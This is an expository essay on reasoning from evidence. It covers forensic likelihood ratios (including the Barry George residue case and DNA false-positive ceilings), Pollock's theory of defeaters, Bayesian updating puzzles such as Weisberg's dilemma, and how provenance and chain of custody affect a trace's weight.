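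*A methodology for constructing narrative Bayesian networks* (Lau, Spindler and Roux, 2025) works through an invented assault. Someone tackles a man outside a bar, and a laboratory finds about 900 red cotton fibres on the victim's T-shirt that it can't distinguish from those in a suspect's hoody. The fibres may have come from another garment, because manufacturers use the same fibres in many garments. Their value as evidence of the suspect's actions depends on his account of the evening. He may offer no explanation, describe innocent contact with the victim, or claim that another person made the tackle.

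Suppose, using made-up probabilities, that the chance of finding this many fibres on a man's shirt is 0.6 after a tackle, 0.3 after a friendly hug and 0.001 if he never touched the hoody. The fibres then favour a tackle over no contact by a factor of 600, but favour a tackle over a hug by a factor of only 2. Even if the fibres came from the hoody beyond reasonable doubt, the court could learn little from them about what the hoody's owner did. For this reason, the International Society for Forensic Genetics tells scientists in *DNA commission of the ISFG assessing the value of forensic biological evidence* not to carry over the value of a DNA profile to questions about activity. The court usually decides whether the activity was an offence. The University of Dundee's *Activity level propositions* points out that a defendant who certainly kicked someone may have done so lawfully.

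A trace can match a suspected source without helping to show what a person did, as in the murder case against Barry George. In April 1999, someone shot the television presenter Jill Dando outside her London home. About a year later, police searched George's flat, and a forensic scientist found a single particle of firearm residue in his coat pocket. It matched the residue in the cartridge case, though a high proportion of ammunition produces such particles. Prosecutors told the jury that the particle was compelling evidence of guilt. *George v R* (2007), the Court of Appeal judgment that quashed the conviction, records that the same scientist later put the probability of finding one or a few particles at 1 in 100 if George was the killer and also at 1 in 100 if he was not. The ratio of these probabilities is 1, so the finding favoured neither hypothesis. The trial evidence had focused on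 how unlikely innocent contamination was, and nobody had told the jury that a particle from the murder was just as unlikely to be in the pocket a year later.

### Rivals left out of the comparison

The forensic scientist in the George case compared guilt with its negation, so one of the two had to be true. When a comparison leaves out some possibilities, the ratio can favour a hypothesis that the evidence makes less probable. Fenton, Jamieson and colleagues (2020), in *On the limitations of probabilistic claims about the probative value*, show this with a lottery of ten tickets, numbered 1 to 10. Joe holds numbers 3, 4 and 5, and Jane holds 1 and 6. A perfectly reliable witness reports that the winning number was from 4 to 10. The probability of this report is 2/3 if Joe won and 1/2 if Jane won, so it favours Joe over Jane by 4/3. But it also lowers the probability that Joe won from 0.3 to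 0.286, because the report is even more probable if an unsold ticket won.

A trace can also make a hypothesis more probable without favouring it over a rival. Suppose the witness had reported seeing a number below 7, and the rival hypothesis was that Janet, who held tickets 1, 2 and 6, had won. The report would be certain whether Joe or Janet had won, so the ratio would be 1, but the probability that Joe won would rise to 0.5.

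Fenton and colleagues object that forensic scientists regularly make this mistake with DNA. The scientists compare the hypothesis that the DNA is the suspect's with the hypothesis that it came from an unrelated person, and then report strong support for the prosecution. This leaves out the suspect's relatives, who are more likely than strangers to share his profile. The defence could do the same by naming only the suspect's identical twin as the alternative. The ratio would then be 1, even though the match still makes it much more probable than before that the DNA is the suspect's.

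A likelihoodist can accept all of these figures, since the law supports only the claim that the report favours Joe over Jane. The criticism is aimed at people who drop the rival's name when they state the result. Fenton and colleagues want the rival to be the plain negation, that the DNA is not the suspect's, but this has a cost. The negation covers every other person who might have left the DNA, and its likelihood is an average over all of them:

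P(E | not-H) = Σ P(E | Hi) × P(Hi | not-H)

The weights P(Hi | not-H) are the probabilities that each of the other possible sources left the trace, if the suspect did not. The likelihood ratio depends on these prior probabilities, and people who disagree about how likely the suspect's brother is to have left the trace will calculate different ratios. A scientist who can't settle the weights could give a separate likelihood for each serious rival, such as the brother or a stranger.

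Even a complete pair of hypotheses can lead to errors if people reword it partway through. Berger, Fenton and others argue in *When ‘neutral’ evidence still has probative value* that the reasoning in the George judgment, taken word for word, may not make the particle neutral. The court also wrote that the particle was no more likely to have come from George's gun than from some other source. If each source had a 1 in 100 chance of leaving a particle, the likelihood ratio would be about 2, because an innocent man could have picked one up only from the other source, while the killer could have done so from either. The particle would then be weak evidence against George rather than neutral.

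### When a search finds nothing

A missing trace is also evidence, and its strength depends on how good the search was. Suppose a search would find the trace 90% of the time if the hidden state is present, and never if it is absent. The probability of finding nothing is then 0.1 if the state is present and 1 if it is absent, so the likelihood ratio is 0.1. If the search would find the trace only 10% of the time, the ratio is 0.9. Someone who initially gave the hidden state a 50% probability would lower it to about 9% after the good search and 47% after the poor one.

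The saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is therefore wrong as a general rule. The prior probability is an average of the two posteriors a search could lead to, weighted by how probable each result is:

P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not-E) × P(H | not-E)

If finding the trace would raise the probability of H, not finding it must lower it. The saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is good advice about poor searches, where the drop is too small to matter. Poor searches can add up, but slowly. If each search has a 10% chance of finding the trace when H is true, it takes 22 failures to bring the likelihood ratio below 0.1. This assumes that the searches fail independently, and repeating a search in the wrong place adds no further evidence.

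If a search is equally likely to find nothing under either hypothesis, finding nothing does not favour one over the other. The scientist in the George case put the probability of finding no residue at 99 in 100 whether or not George was the killer, so finding none in his pocket would not have helped to clear him.

DNA analysts face the same problem when a sample is very small. A DNA profile records which variants, called alleles, a person has at a series of places on the chromosomes. A missing allele would be enough to exclude a suspect if the sample were large, clean and from one person, but in a tiny sample the laboratory may have failed to detect it. Fenton and colleagues describe a case, based on a real one, in which the suspect's full pair of alleles was missing at four places. The software allowed for failures of detection and still reported a ratio of 4 million in favour of including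 him. Whether that figure is reasonable depends on how well the software estimates such failures, and Fenton and colleagues suspect that it wrongly treats them as independent.

### When rivals predict the same traces

If two hypotheses give every possible trace the same probability, every likelihood ratio between them is 1, and no evidence will change the odds. Philosophers call this *underdetermination*, and statisticians call a hidden state *identifiable* when it has no such rival. Van Fraassen's standard example is the absolute space that Newton believed in. Newton's laws predict the same observations whether the solar system is at rest in that space or moving through it at a constant speed. A person may still prefer one hypothesis because it is simpler, but that preference comes from the prior.

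Background assumptions create a different kind of underdetermination. The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that a hypothesis makes predictions only together with background assumptions, so a failed prediction doesn't show whether the hypothesis or one of the assumptions is false. In the nineteenth century, the planet Uranus departed from the path that astronomers had calculated from Newton's theory. They kept the theory, supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and found Neptune. Mercury also departed from its calculated path, and some astronomers again proposed an unknown planet. That planet didn't exist, and Einstein later replaced Newton's theory of gravity.

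Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued that underdetermination is often temporary because a hypothesis's predictions depend on assumptions that can change as scientists learn more. Two hypotheses that predict the same traces today may therefore predict different ones later, as happened with the colours of dinosaurs. Until then, anyone who has to choose between them must rely on the traces already available.

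Underdetermination can remain even after a trace has ruled out nearly everything. Fenton and colleagues imagine that each person owns three numbered balls, each showing a random digit from 0 to 9. Two unknown people drop their balls into three pots, one ball in each. The first pot ends up with 1 and 7, the second with 2 and 8, and the third with 3 and 9. Fred's digits are 1, 2 and 3, so they all appear. The pots favour the hypothesis that someone with Fred's digits took part by a ratio of about 166. But four different pairs of people would have left exactly these balls:

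- 1, 2, 3 and 7, 8, 9
- 1, 2, 9 and 7, 8, 3
- 1, 8, 3 and 7, 2, 9
- 1, 8, 9 and 7, 2, 3

Only the first pair includes Fred's digits, so with no other information, the probability that someone with his digits took part is 1/4. With ten pots, each holding two different digits, there would be 512 possible pairs. The ratio would be very large, but the probability would be only 1/512.

The balls stand for the alleles in a sample of DNA from two people. An analyst can see which alleles are present but not which ones came from the same person. If one person left much more DNA than the other, the amounts can help her separate the two profiles. If both left about the same amount, she needs another kind of trace.

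## How evidential support is defeated

The wet pavement stopped being evidence of rain once the woman at the window heard about the street-cleaning lorry. Philosophers call such information a *defeater*, and most start from the account that the American philosopher John Pollock developed from the late 1960s on.

### Two ways to lose support

A customer in an antique shop sees a vase that looks red and concludes that it is red. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* describes Roderick Chisholm's argument that the way a thing looks is a good but defeasible reason to believe it is that way. The customer would lose this reason to believe the vase is red if she learned that all the light in the shop was red. Pollock turned this idea into a general theory with two kinds of defeater.

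A *rebutting defeater* gives her a reason to believe the opposite conclusion. For instance, the shop's catalogue may describe the vase as white. An *undercutting defeater* gives her a reason to doubt that the usual connection between premise and conclusion holds in this case. The red light is an undercutting defeater. Red and white vases both look red in it, so the vase's look no longer helps her tell which colour it is, though the light gives her no reason to think that the vase isn't red.

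McGrath (2021), in *Undercutting Defeat*, sets out the definitions that Pollock and Joseph Cruz published in 1999. Put a little more simply, they are:

- A state of mind is a *reason* to believe Q if a person could become justified in believing Q on the basis of being in that state.
- A *defeater* of this reason is a second state which, combined with the first, is no longer a reason to believe Q.
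- A *rebutting defeater* is a defeater that is also a reason to believe that Q is false.
- An *undercutting defeater* is a defeater that is also a reason to doubt or deny that the person would be in the first state only if Q were true.

If the reason for believing a conclusion Q is a belief in a premise P, an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that P would be true only if Q were. Pollock and Cruz shorten this to a doubt that P guarantees Q in the circumstances. Wet pavement doesn't guarantee rain, so "guarantees" is too strong if taken literally. McGrath uses the word interchangeably with "supports", because the defeaters he discusses are reasons to deny that P even strongly supports Q.

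A defeater may also weaken a reason without removing it. McGrath imagines someone who believes, because of a news report, that an official persuaded a witness to lie under oath. This person then learns that the reporters relied entirely on one anonymous source with personal interests at stake. The discovery makes the report a weaker reason to think the official guilty, though it doesn't suggest that he is innocent. A single piece of information can rebut and undercut at once. If the shopkeeper admits that he puts his white vases under red lamps, the customer has a reason to think that the vase is white and a reason to distrust how it looks.

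### Which conclusions stand

People have to infer defeaters from evidence too, so further information can defeat a defeater. Suppose another customer tells the woman that the light is red, and the shop assistant then tells her that he was lying. She now has three steps of reasoning:

1. The vase looks red, so it is red.
2. The man said that the light is red, so the light is red.
3. The assistant said that the man was lying, so he was lying.

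*John Pollock's System* (Koons, 2021) gives Pollock's rule for deciding which of these conclusions she should accept. A step stands if and only if all the steps it directly rests on stand and everything that defeats it is itself defeated. Nothing defeats step 3, so it stands. Step 3 defeats step 2, the only defeater of step 1, so she can again conclude that the vase is red.

| What she has heard | "The vase is red" | "The light is red" | "The man was lying" |
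|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Stands | | |
| The man | Defeated | Stands | |
| The man and the assistant | Stands | Defeated | Stands |

If she had gone on to infer that the vase would match her red curtains, that conclusion would hold only as long as step 1 did. If she then discovered that the assistant calls this man a liar whatever he says, that would defeat step 3 and restore step 2, and she would lose her reason to call the vase red. To judge a conclusion, she therefore has to trace each objection back to a step that nothing defeats, rather than count the objections.

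Sometimes there is no such step, because two arguments defeat each other. Suppose the customer has never seen the vase, and two equally reliable catalogues describe it, one as red and the other as white. If the argument for red stands, it defeats the argument for white, and nothing else prevents the argument for red from standing. But the rule is equally satisfied if the argument for white stands and the argument for red is defeated. Pollock calls a step *provisionally defeated* if it stands on some of the assignments that satisfy the rule and not on others. A conclusion is warranted only if it stands on all of them, so the customer should not accept either colour.

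A provisionally defeated argument can still block another one. Suppose the vase looks red to the customer, but two equally reliable people disagree about whether the light is red. She can conclude that the vase is red if the argument for normal light stands, but not if the argument for red light does. Since neither argument prevails, she isn't warranted in believing that the vase is red, even though she isn't warranted in believing that the light is red either.

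An argument can defeat itself. Suppose a man tells the customer that nothing he says is reliable. If she believes him, she has a reason not to believe him. Her step from his words to his unreliability can't stand, because it would then have a defeater that stands. It can't count as defeated either, because its only defeater is itself and would be defeated too. Since no assignment can give the step either status, none leaves it standing, and Pollock classes any such step as defeated outright. She therefore shouldn't accept the man's claim on his word alone.

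### Defeaters that nobody has noticed

If the light in the shop is red but the customer has no reason to suspect it, she can still reasonably believe that the vase is red. Even if she is right, many philosophers would deny that she knows it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* distinguishes two kinds of defeaters. Mental state defeaters are experiences or beliefs that reduce or remove a person's justification. Propositional defeaters are truths, often unknown to the person, that prevent a justified true belief from being knowledge. In an example from Alvin Goldman, Henry drives through a town full of papier-mâché barns and happens to look at one of the few real ones. His belief that he sees a barn is true and reasonable, but he would have been wrong if he had looked almost anywhere else.

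A person can know something even if there is a truth that would have changed her mind had she learned it. Keith Lehrer and Thomas Paxson described a witness who sees Tom Grabit steal a library book. Tom's mother has claimed that he was abroad that day and that his identical twin was at the library. Hearing this would have given the witness good reason to doubt what he saw. But the mother is a compulsive liar and there is no twin, so most people judge that the witness knew Tom was the thief. Some philosophers explain this judgment by holding that a truth prevents knowledge only if no further truth defeats it. On this view, the mother's claim fails as a defeater for the same reason as the claim about the light in the shop.

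Others think that what matters is how easily the person could have found the information. Gilbert Harman imagines a friend, Donald, who really is in Italy for the summer but arranges for letters to arrive postmarked San Francisco. Perhaps someone who has these letters unopened at home doesn't know that Donald is in Italy, even though she is right that he is. A person who has found no defeater can't tell from her existing evidence whether she has missed one. How much this should reassure her depends on how well she has looked, as with any other missing trace.

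### The milk taster and the pollster

Scott Sturgeon argued in 2014 that Pollock had misunderstood undercutting. In his main example, which McGrath revises slightly, a woman judges whether milk has gone off. She thinks she goes by taste but actually goes by smell. After she decides a batch is fine, someone gives her misleading information that she is hallucinating smells. This gives her a reason to doubt that she would have this smell experience only if the milk were fine, which undercuts her belief by Pollock's definition, in the simplified version McGrath uses. But it seems reasonable for her to keep the belief, because as far as she can tell, she didn't base it on smell.

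Sturgeon concluded that doubts about a source undercut a belief only if the person also thinks the belief comes from that source. Rebutting defeaters, which are evidence that the belief is false, don't depend on what the person thinks about the belief's source, so on his view the two kinds of defeater work in fundamentally different ways.

Casullo (2018), in *Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters*, rejects this conclusion. He imagines a person with one source that supports a claim and another that supports its denial equally strongly. Someone could hold that the sources cancel out only if the person believes they are equally strong, but Sturgeon can't, because he holds that rebutting doesn't depend on beliefs about one's evidence. Casullo sees no reason why undercutting should depend on such beliefs if rebutting doesn't. McGrath agrees that rebutting doesn't depend on them. Young children and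 animals can presumably have evidence on both sides of a question without being able to think about its strength. But McGrath points out that this doesn't settle how undercutting works.

His own answer is that Pollock is right about beliefs that people infer from premises and Sturgeon is right about beliefs that come straight from experience. The case for Pollock uses a pollster who asks 1,000 randomly chosen Texans how they will vote. When 87 per cent answer Republican, he infers that roughly 87 per cent of Texans will vote that way. He then learns that the respondents chose their answers by tossing a coin. He loses his reason for the conclusion, and he doesn't have to think about where his own belief came from for this to happen. It is enough that he now has reason to doubt that the premise supports the conclusion. McGrath adds that he would lose it even if he wrongly thought that his belief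 rested on something else. (The figures are badly chosen, since a thousand fair coins would practically never produce 87 per cent. The example works better if the respondents read out answers that somebody had written for them.)

The milk taster's experience led directly to her belief, without any inference from a premise about smell, so learning that the experience might be misleading gives her no reason to change her mind unless she knows she relied on it. If she did know, she would have what McGrath calls a *higher-order defeater*, a reason to think that her belief has an unreliable basis. He argues that Sturgeon has found this third kind of defeater rather than a better account of undercutting. Someone who wrongly thinks she relies on taste, and learns that her taste is unreliable, has a higher-order defeater even though nothing is wrong with the source she actually uses.

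On this view, if the customer's belief about the vase's colour comes straight from experience, the red light defeats it only with the help of a belief about her own mind. But if asked why she doubts the colour, she would more naturally say that a vase that looks red in this light could easily be white. McGrath therefore suggests that people infer an object's colour from how it looks, and that its look is a fact about the object rather than about them. He admits that this may make perception seem too intellectual, but doesn't try to answer that objection.

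Much of the difficulty disappears when people reason from public traces. If an analyst writes that a bloodstain came from the suspect because the DNA matches, a colleague can challenge that inference without knowing anything about her mind. The difficulty returns when people forget their sources. Someone who remembers a claim but not which newspaper it came from is in much the same position as the milk taster. If he later learns that this newspaper invented its stories, he won't know that he should give up the claim.

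### The red light in numbers

Pollock's rule takes it as settled which steps defeat which, and it doesn't measure how much support is left. A probability model can do this. Suppose that before looking at the vase, the customer gives it a probability of 0.1 of being red and gives the shop a probability of 0.05 of having red light. She treats the two as independent. In normal light, the vase looks red with probability 0.99 if it is red and 0.01 if it isn't. In red light, it always looks red. There are four possible combinations:

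| Vase and light | Probability before looking | Probability of looking red | Product | Probability after it looks red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red vase, normal light | 0.095 | 0.99 | 0.09405 | 0.616 |
| Red vase, red light | 0.005 | 1 | 0.00500 | 0.033 |
| Other colour, normal light | 0.855 | 0.01 | 0.00855 | 0.056 |
| Other colour, red light | 0.045 | 1 | 0.04500 | 0.295 |

The products add up to 0.1526, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. The probability that the vase is red is now 0.616 + 0.033, or about 0.65. The likelihood ratio gives the same answer. A red vase looks red with probability 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 = 0.9905, and a vase of another colour does so with probability 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.0595. The ratio is about 16.6, which turns prior odds of 1 to 9 into posterior odds of about 1.85 to 1. If she had been certain that the light was normal, the ratio would have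 been 99 and the probability about 0.92. A 5 per cent chance of red light therefore removes most of the strength of the evidence, even before anyone mentions the lamps.

The vase's red appearance also raises the probability that the light is red, from 0.05 to about 0.33. Red vases are uncommon, so this one had only about an 11 per cent chance of looking red in normal light, but it was certain to look red in red light.

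If the customer learns that the light is red, only two rows of the table remain. The probability that the vase is red becomes 0.005/0.050, or 0.1, which is what it was before she looked. The red light undercuts the evidence without being evidence that the vase is another colour. Before she looked, learning about the light would not have changed the probability that the vase was red. The colours of the vase and the light became dependent only because either could explain why the vase looked red.

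A rebutting defeater can lead to the same probability. Suppose that instead of learning about the light, she finds the vase listed as white in the catalogue, and that this entry is 16.6 times as probable if the vase isn't red as if it is, whatever the light. The probability of red again falls to 0.1. If she then learns that the light is red, it falls to about 0.007, because the vase's appearance no longer supports red and the catalogue entry still counts against it. On its own, the entry also raises the probability of red light from 0.33 to about 0.76, since red light would explain why a vase that is probably white looks red. Evidence against a conclusion is often also evidence that something is wrong with the reasons for it, so Pollock's two kinds of defeater are easier to separate by definition than in practice.

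In the model, the effect of learning that the man in the shop is a liar depends on how he lied. If he is 20 times as likely to say that the light is red when it is as when it isn't, his statement lowers the probability of a red vase from 0.65 to about 0.18. If the customer then learns that he would have said it whatever the light, the statement is no evidence about the light, and the probability returns to 0.65. If the customer instead learns that he knew what the light was like and lied about it, the light must be normal, and the probability rises to 0.92. Under Pollock's rule, step 1 stands again in both cases.

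### Weisberg's dilemma

In the model, the customer learns that the vase *looks* red and uses that to work out the probability that it *is* red. But people often seem to see directly that a thing is red, without thinking about how it looks. In 2009 the philosopher Jonathan Weisberg showed that this is a problem for Bayesians.

Ordinary Bayesian updating, called *conditionalization*, assumes that people become certain of what they learn. Richard Jeffrey proposed a more general rule for experiences that leave them less than certain, such as a brief look at a patch of colour in poor light. The experience directly changes the probability of some proposition, here R, that the vase is red. The rule then works out the new probability of any other proposition A. If P0 stands for probabilities before the experience and P1 for those after it, then

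P1(A) = P0(A | R) × P1(R) + P0(A | not-R) × P1(not-R)

Jeffrey's rule leaves every probability conditional on R, and every probability conditional on not-R, as it was before. Philosophers call this property *rigidity*. Let L be the proposition that the light is red, and suppose that seeing the vase directly raises the probability of R from 0.1 to 0.65. Weisberg's problem then follows in four steps:

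1. Colour and light are independent at first, so P0(L | R) = P0(L | not-R) = 0.05.
2. By rigidity, P1(L | R) = P1(L | not-R) = 0.05.
3. Therefore P1(L) = 0.05 × 0.65 + 0.05 × 0.35 = 0.05.
4. Since P1(L | R) = P1(L), colour and light are still independent, and so P1(R | L) = P1(R) = 0.65.

If the customer now learns that the light is red, she must keep her probability that the vase is red at 0.65, so the undercutting defeater has no effect.

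Weisberg called this a dilemma because people want two things from a rule for updating. The order in which evidence arrives should not matter, and what an experience justifies should depend on background beliefs, a view called *confirmational holism*. Jeffrey's rule seems to make order matter. If one glimpse sets the probability of red at 0.65 and another sets it at 0.4, the customer ends up with whichever number came last. Marc Lange had replied that swapping the numbers isn't the same as swapping the experiences, because the number an experience leads to depends on the person's earlier beliefs.

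Lange's reply lets background beliefs influence the numbers that go into the rule, which seems to be what holism requires. But as Gallow explains in *How to Learn from Theory-Dependent Evidence*, this does not solve the problem of undercutting, because Jeffrey's rule keeps colour and light independent afterwards no matter how the customer's background beliefs lead her to 0.65.

### Changing the inputs or changing the rule

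Wagner (2011), in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, replies that Weisberg misapplied Jeffrey's rule, because rigidity clearly fails in cases like this one. The vase example supports him, since after the vase looks red, the probability of red light if the vase is not red should rise from 0.05 to about 0.84, but rigidity would keep it at 0.05. Wagner argues that the rule allows undercutting when a reasoner applies it to a suitable set of possibilities.

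Miller (2016), in *Updating, undermining, and perceptual learning*, describes such a set. In his example, a father sees that his daughter's new bicycle looks green, but isn't sure whether a colleague has slipped him a drug that distorts colours. The father should apply the rule to all four combinations of colour (green or not) and drug (taken or not), rather than to green and not green. In the shop, the customer would use the last column of the table above as the rule's input. Rigidity then preserves only the probabilities given each combination, and the combinations themselves already make red light count against a red vase.

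Weisberg objects that the rule then explains too little. An updating rule should explain how an experience and background beliefs lead to new beliefs, but here someone has to work out the four numbers before applying the rule. Miller accepts that the Bayesian theory explains less this way, but replies that Jeffrey's rule always needed numbers from outside. Suppose that seeing a ball makes someone 0.7 confident that it is red and 0.9 confident that it is spherical. The probability that it is both could be anything from 0.6 to 0.7, and applying Jeffrey's rule requires that number too. This is a good defence of the rule's consistency, but it also means that how a defeater should affect someone's beliefs depends mostly on inputs that the rule doesn't supply.

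Huber (2014) argues in *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm* that the customer in Weisberg's case should not change her mind when she learns about the light. If her experience only makes red more probable, she has no view about what caused the change. For all she believes, it could have come from testimony or a lapse of rationality, so she has no reason to think that red light would cast doubt on it. She is in the same position as the milk taster, who doesn't connect her belief with her sense of smell. This account is convincing for someone who has lost track of her source, but most people who see a vase know that they saw it, and their probabilities should reflect that.

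Gallow instead proposes a new rule, based on the idea that what evidence an experience provides can depend on facts the person isn't sure about. If the light is normal, the customer's evidence is that the vase is red. If the light is red, she has no evidence about its colour. She should update separately within each possibility and then take the average, weighted by how probable she thought each kind of light:

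P1(R) = 1 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.955

If she later learns that the light is red, the probability returns to 0.1, as it should.

She could not get the same result by updating on the statement "if the light is normal, the vase is red". Gallow shows this with a cube that is equally likely to be red or green, under a light that has a 10 per cent chance of being a trick light. The trick light is equally likely to make the cube look either colour. If the cube looked red, updating on "if the light is normal, the cube is red" would raise the probability of trick lighting from 0.10 to 0.18. If it looked green, updating on the corresponding statement about green would raise the probability by the same amount. She would therefore know before looking that she would become more suspicious of the light, whatever she saw. Someone could sell her a bet that pays $110 if the lighting is normal for $99, which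 she considers fair, and buy it back for $90 after she looked, leaving her with a certain loss of $9.

Gallow's basic rule never changes the probability of the background possibilities, so it leaves red light at 0.05 in the shop. That is right for his cube but wrong for the vase, because the vase is much more likely to look red in red light than in normal light. He recognises this and extends the rule so that background possibilities gain or lose probability according to how probable they made the evidence they share. The vase's looking red is evidence under both kinds of light, so the extended rule raises red light to 0.33, and the vase then has a probability of about 0.71 of being red. This is higher than 0.65 because the rule, as used here, treats the vase as certainly red if the light is normal, which ignores the 1 per cent of non-red vases that look red in normal light.

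### Doubting how it looked

The model with four combinations avoids Weisberg's problem because the customer updates on how the vase looks, which depends on both its colour and the light. But the same problem arises again, because she might also be wrong about how the vase looks. Gallow imagines that someone has secretly given the observer a drug that makes her an unreliable judge of how colours appear to her. Once the customer has updated on "the vase looks red", she gives it a probability of 1, which no later updating can lower. Learning about the drug would therefore leave her probability that the vase is red at 0.65.

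She could update instead on "it seemed to me that the vase looked red", and include the drug among the possible causes. Suppose the prior probability that she took the drug is 0.01, independent of the vase and the light, and that the drug would make anything seem to look red. Her probability that the vase is red is then about 0.62 rather than 0.65, and learning that she had taken the drug would bring it back to 0.1. But now she is certain of how the vase seemed to look, and someone could raise a doubt about that too. Miller notes that updating on appearances is a complete solution only if beliefs about appearances can't be undercut. Philosophers disagree about whether they can be.

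Public traces can be undercut in this way. A detective who becomes certain that a suspect's DNA matched can't later become less certain by updating on the news that the laboratory swapped two samples. She should instead update on the fact that the report records a match, and include handling errors and forgery among its possible causes. If she left out a possibility that turns out to matter, she has to recalculate from the probabilities she had before the report.

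## How a trace's history changes its weight

To judge how likely swapped samples or forgery were, a detective reading a laboratory report needs the provenance of both the report and the bloodstain it describes. Provenance has four parts. *Origin* is whatever produced the trace. *Custody* is who held it, where and for how long. *Transformation* is whatever changed it on the way, such as copying a document, cropping a photograph or extracting DNA from a stain. The *record* is how anyone knows the other three.

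A trace can lose much of its value as evidence when the record of where it came from is missing. Suppose a farmer ploughs up a Roman coin and dies without telling anyone where he found it. The coin hasn't changed, but an archaeologist can no longer use it to date the field, and a buyer can't rule out that it's a forgery.

### How archives, courts and data systems record provenance

Archivists have had rules about provenance since the nineteenth century. The Society of American Archivists defines provenance as information about the origins, custody and ownership of an item or collection. The *principle of provenance* requires archivists to keep records from different sources separate and in the order their creator kept them. According to the International Society for Knowledge Organization (ISKO), the Berlin Academy of Science advised the Prussian government in 1819 to keep the records of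 different regions and bodies separate, because sorting by theme had broken up the archives. In 1841 a French official, Natalis de Wailly, issued instructions based on *respect des fonds*. A fonds is all the records that one person or organisation created or received, and French archivists still rearranged papers within it by subject. The Society of American Archivists notes that Prussian archivists later made the rule stricter.

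The order in which papers are filed can be evidence. If a minister's office filed an undated flood warning between two letters from March, the warning probably reached the office in March. An archivist who moves the warning to a folder on floods destroys that evidence, even though the text of the warning stays the same.

Applying the principle can also hide a trace's origin. The society's dictionary quotes a study of photographs that private collectors had donated. Archivists filed them under the collectors' names, which preserved part of the record of custody but obscured that the photographs came from the work of a man named Worcester.

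Courts rely on a *chain of custody*, a log of everyone who held an exhibit after it was collected and the time of each handover. Prakken's *Analysing reasoning about evidence with formal models of argumentation* explains why such a log helps, using a principle from Pollock that if something was true at one time, that is a defeasible reason to believe it is still true later. A tube that held the victim's blood on Monday presumably still holds it on Friday. This reason is weaker if the tube stood for a day where anyone could reach it. The log shows the court any periods when it has to assume that nothing happened to the tube. A gap in the log doesn't prove tampering, but nobody would have recorded any tampering that happened during it.

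Computer scientists needed something more general, because a dataset may have many sources and pass through many programs. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, describes provenance using three kinds of thing:

- An *entity* is a physical, digital or conceptual thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file or a car.
- An *activity* takes place over a period of time and uses or produces entities.
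- An *agent* bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity. It may be a person, an organisation or a running program.

The standard can treat a car in Boston and the same car in Cambridge as two entities, and the drive between the cities as the activity that used the first and generated the second. A buyer could trace the car back through that drive to its purchase, its shipping, its manufacture in Korea and its design in Japan.

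W3C counts one entity as derived from another only if the earlier one influenced it. If a painter mixes a colour but never puts it on the canvas, the activity of painting used the colour, but the picture does not derive from it. Someone therefore has to judge which inputs influenced the result. When an officer swabs a bloodstain, the sample derives from the swab as well as the stain, but a chain of custody that begins when the officer seals the sample leaves out the swab's time in the factory and warehouse.

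### The ceiling on a DNA match

A short calculation shows how much the possibility of error weakens a DNA match. Let S be the proposition that a specimen came from the suspect, M that the suspect's profile really matches the specimen's, and R that the laboratory reports a match. Urbaniak gives the derivation in *False positives in DNA identification 3*, drawing on earlier forensic research. It assumes that the laboratory reports every true match. If the specimen came from the suspect, the profiles match and the laboratory reports it, so P(R | S) = 1.

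If the specimen came from someone else, the laboratory could still report a match in two ways. The other person may happen to have the same profile as the suspect, and the probability of this is the *random match probability* (RMP). Otherwise the profiles differ, and the laboratory may report a match by mistake. The probability that it does so when the profiles differ is the *false positive probability* (FPP). Together these give

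P(R | not-S) = P(M | not-S) × P(R | M) + P(not-M | not-S) × P(R | not-M)

= RMP × 1 + (1 − RMP) × FPP

The likelihood ratio of a reported match is therefore

1 / (RMP + FPP × (1 − RMP))

| Random match probability | No false positives | FPP of 1 in 10,000 | FPP of 1 in 1,000 | FPP of 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1,000,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 1 in a million | 1,000,000 | 9,901 | 999 | 100 |
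| 1 in a thousand | 1,000 | 909 | 500 | 91 |

(Urbaniak labels the curves on his graph one in a billion and one in a thousand but plots values ten times as large, so his formula is right but his example figures are not.)

With a random match probability of one in a billion and a false positive probability of one in a thousand, the ratio is about 1,000, not a billion. A test that is a thousand times less discriminating gives almost the same ratio. The denominator can be written as FPP + RMP × (1 − FPP), which is never smaller than FPP, so the ratio can't exceed 1/FPP, however rare the profile is. More careful handling raises that limit, but examining more places on the chromosomes doesn't. In the top row of the table, making false positives ten times rarer makes the match ten times stronger.

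The same limit applies to any trace. Let a be the probability that the trace would arise in some other way if the hidden state were absent. Then P(E | not-H) is at least a, and P(E | H) is at most 1, so the likelihood ratio can't exceed 1/a.

Thompson and Newman (2015), in *Lay understanding of forensic statistics*, consider three ways in which a DNA match could incriminate an innocent person: coincidence, laboratory error and a frame-up. If the probability of an error is 1 in 1,000, the probability that someone planted the DNA is 1 in 500, and the two are independent, the likelihood ratio falls to about 330, even when the probability of a coincidence is only one in a billion. Thompson and Newman asked 541 people, recruited online, to judge a hypothetical criminal case and estimate these three risks. The weight participants gave to DNA evidence was consistent with a Bayesian model based on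 their own estimates, though they gave shoeprints less weight than the model implied. This is evidence that people can take a trace's history into account, but it doesn't show that they estimated the risks accurately. A juror who wrongly thinks laboratory errors are practically impossible could reason consistently and still give a match far too much weight.

The ceiling matters most when there is little other evidence. If the other evidence makes the odds 2 to 1 that the suspect was the source, a match with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 raises them to 2,000 to 1, which leaves little doubt. If police found him by searching a large database and the prior odds are 1 to 1,000, the same match raises them only to even. Ignoring laboratory error would put them at a million to one.

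False positive probabilities are hard to estimate. Laboratories take proficiency tests, but the results may understate the error rate if analysts know they are being tested or the samples are easier than those in real cases. A general rate also may not fit a particular case. For example, an analyst is more likely to cross-contaminate the suspect's sample and the crime scene sample when handling them side by side than when handling them months apart.

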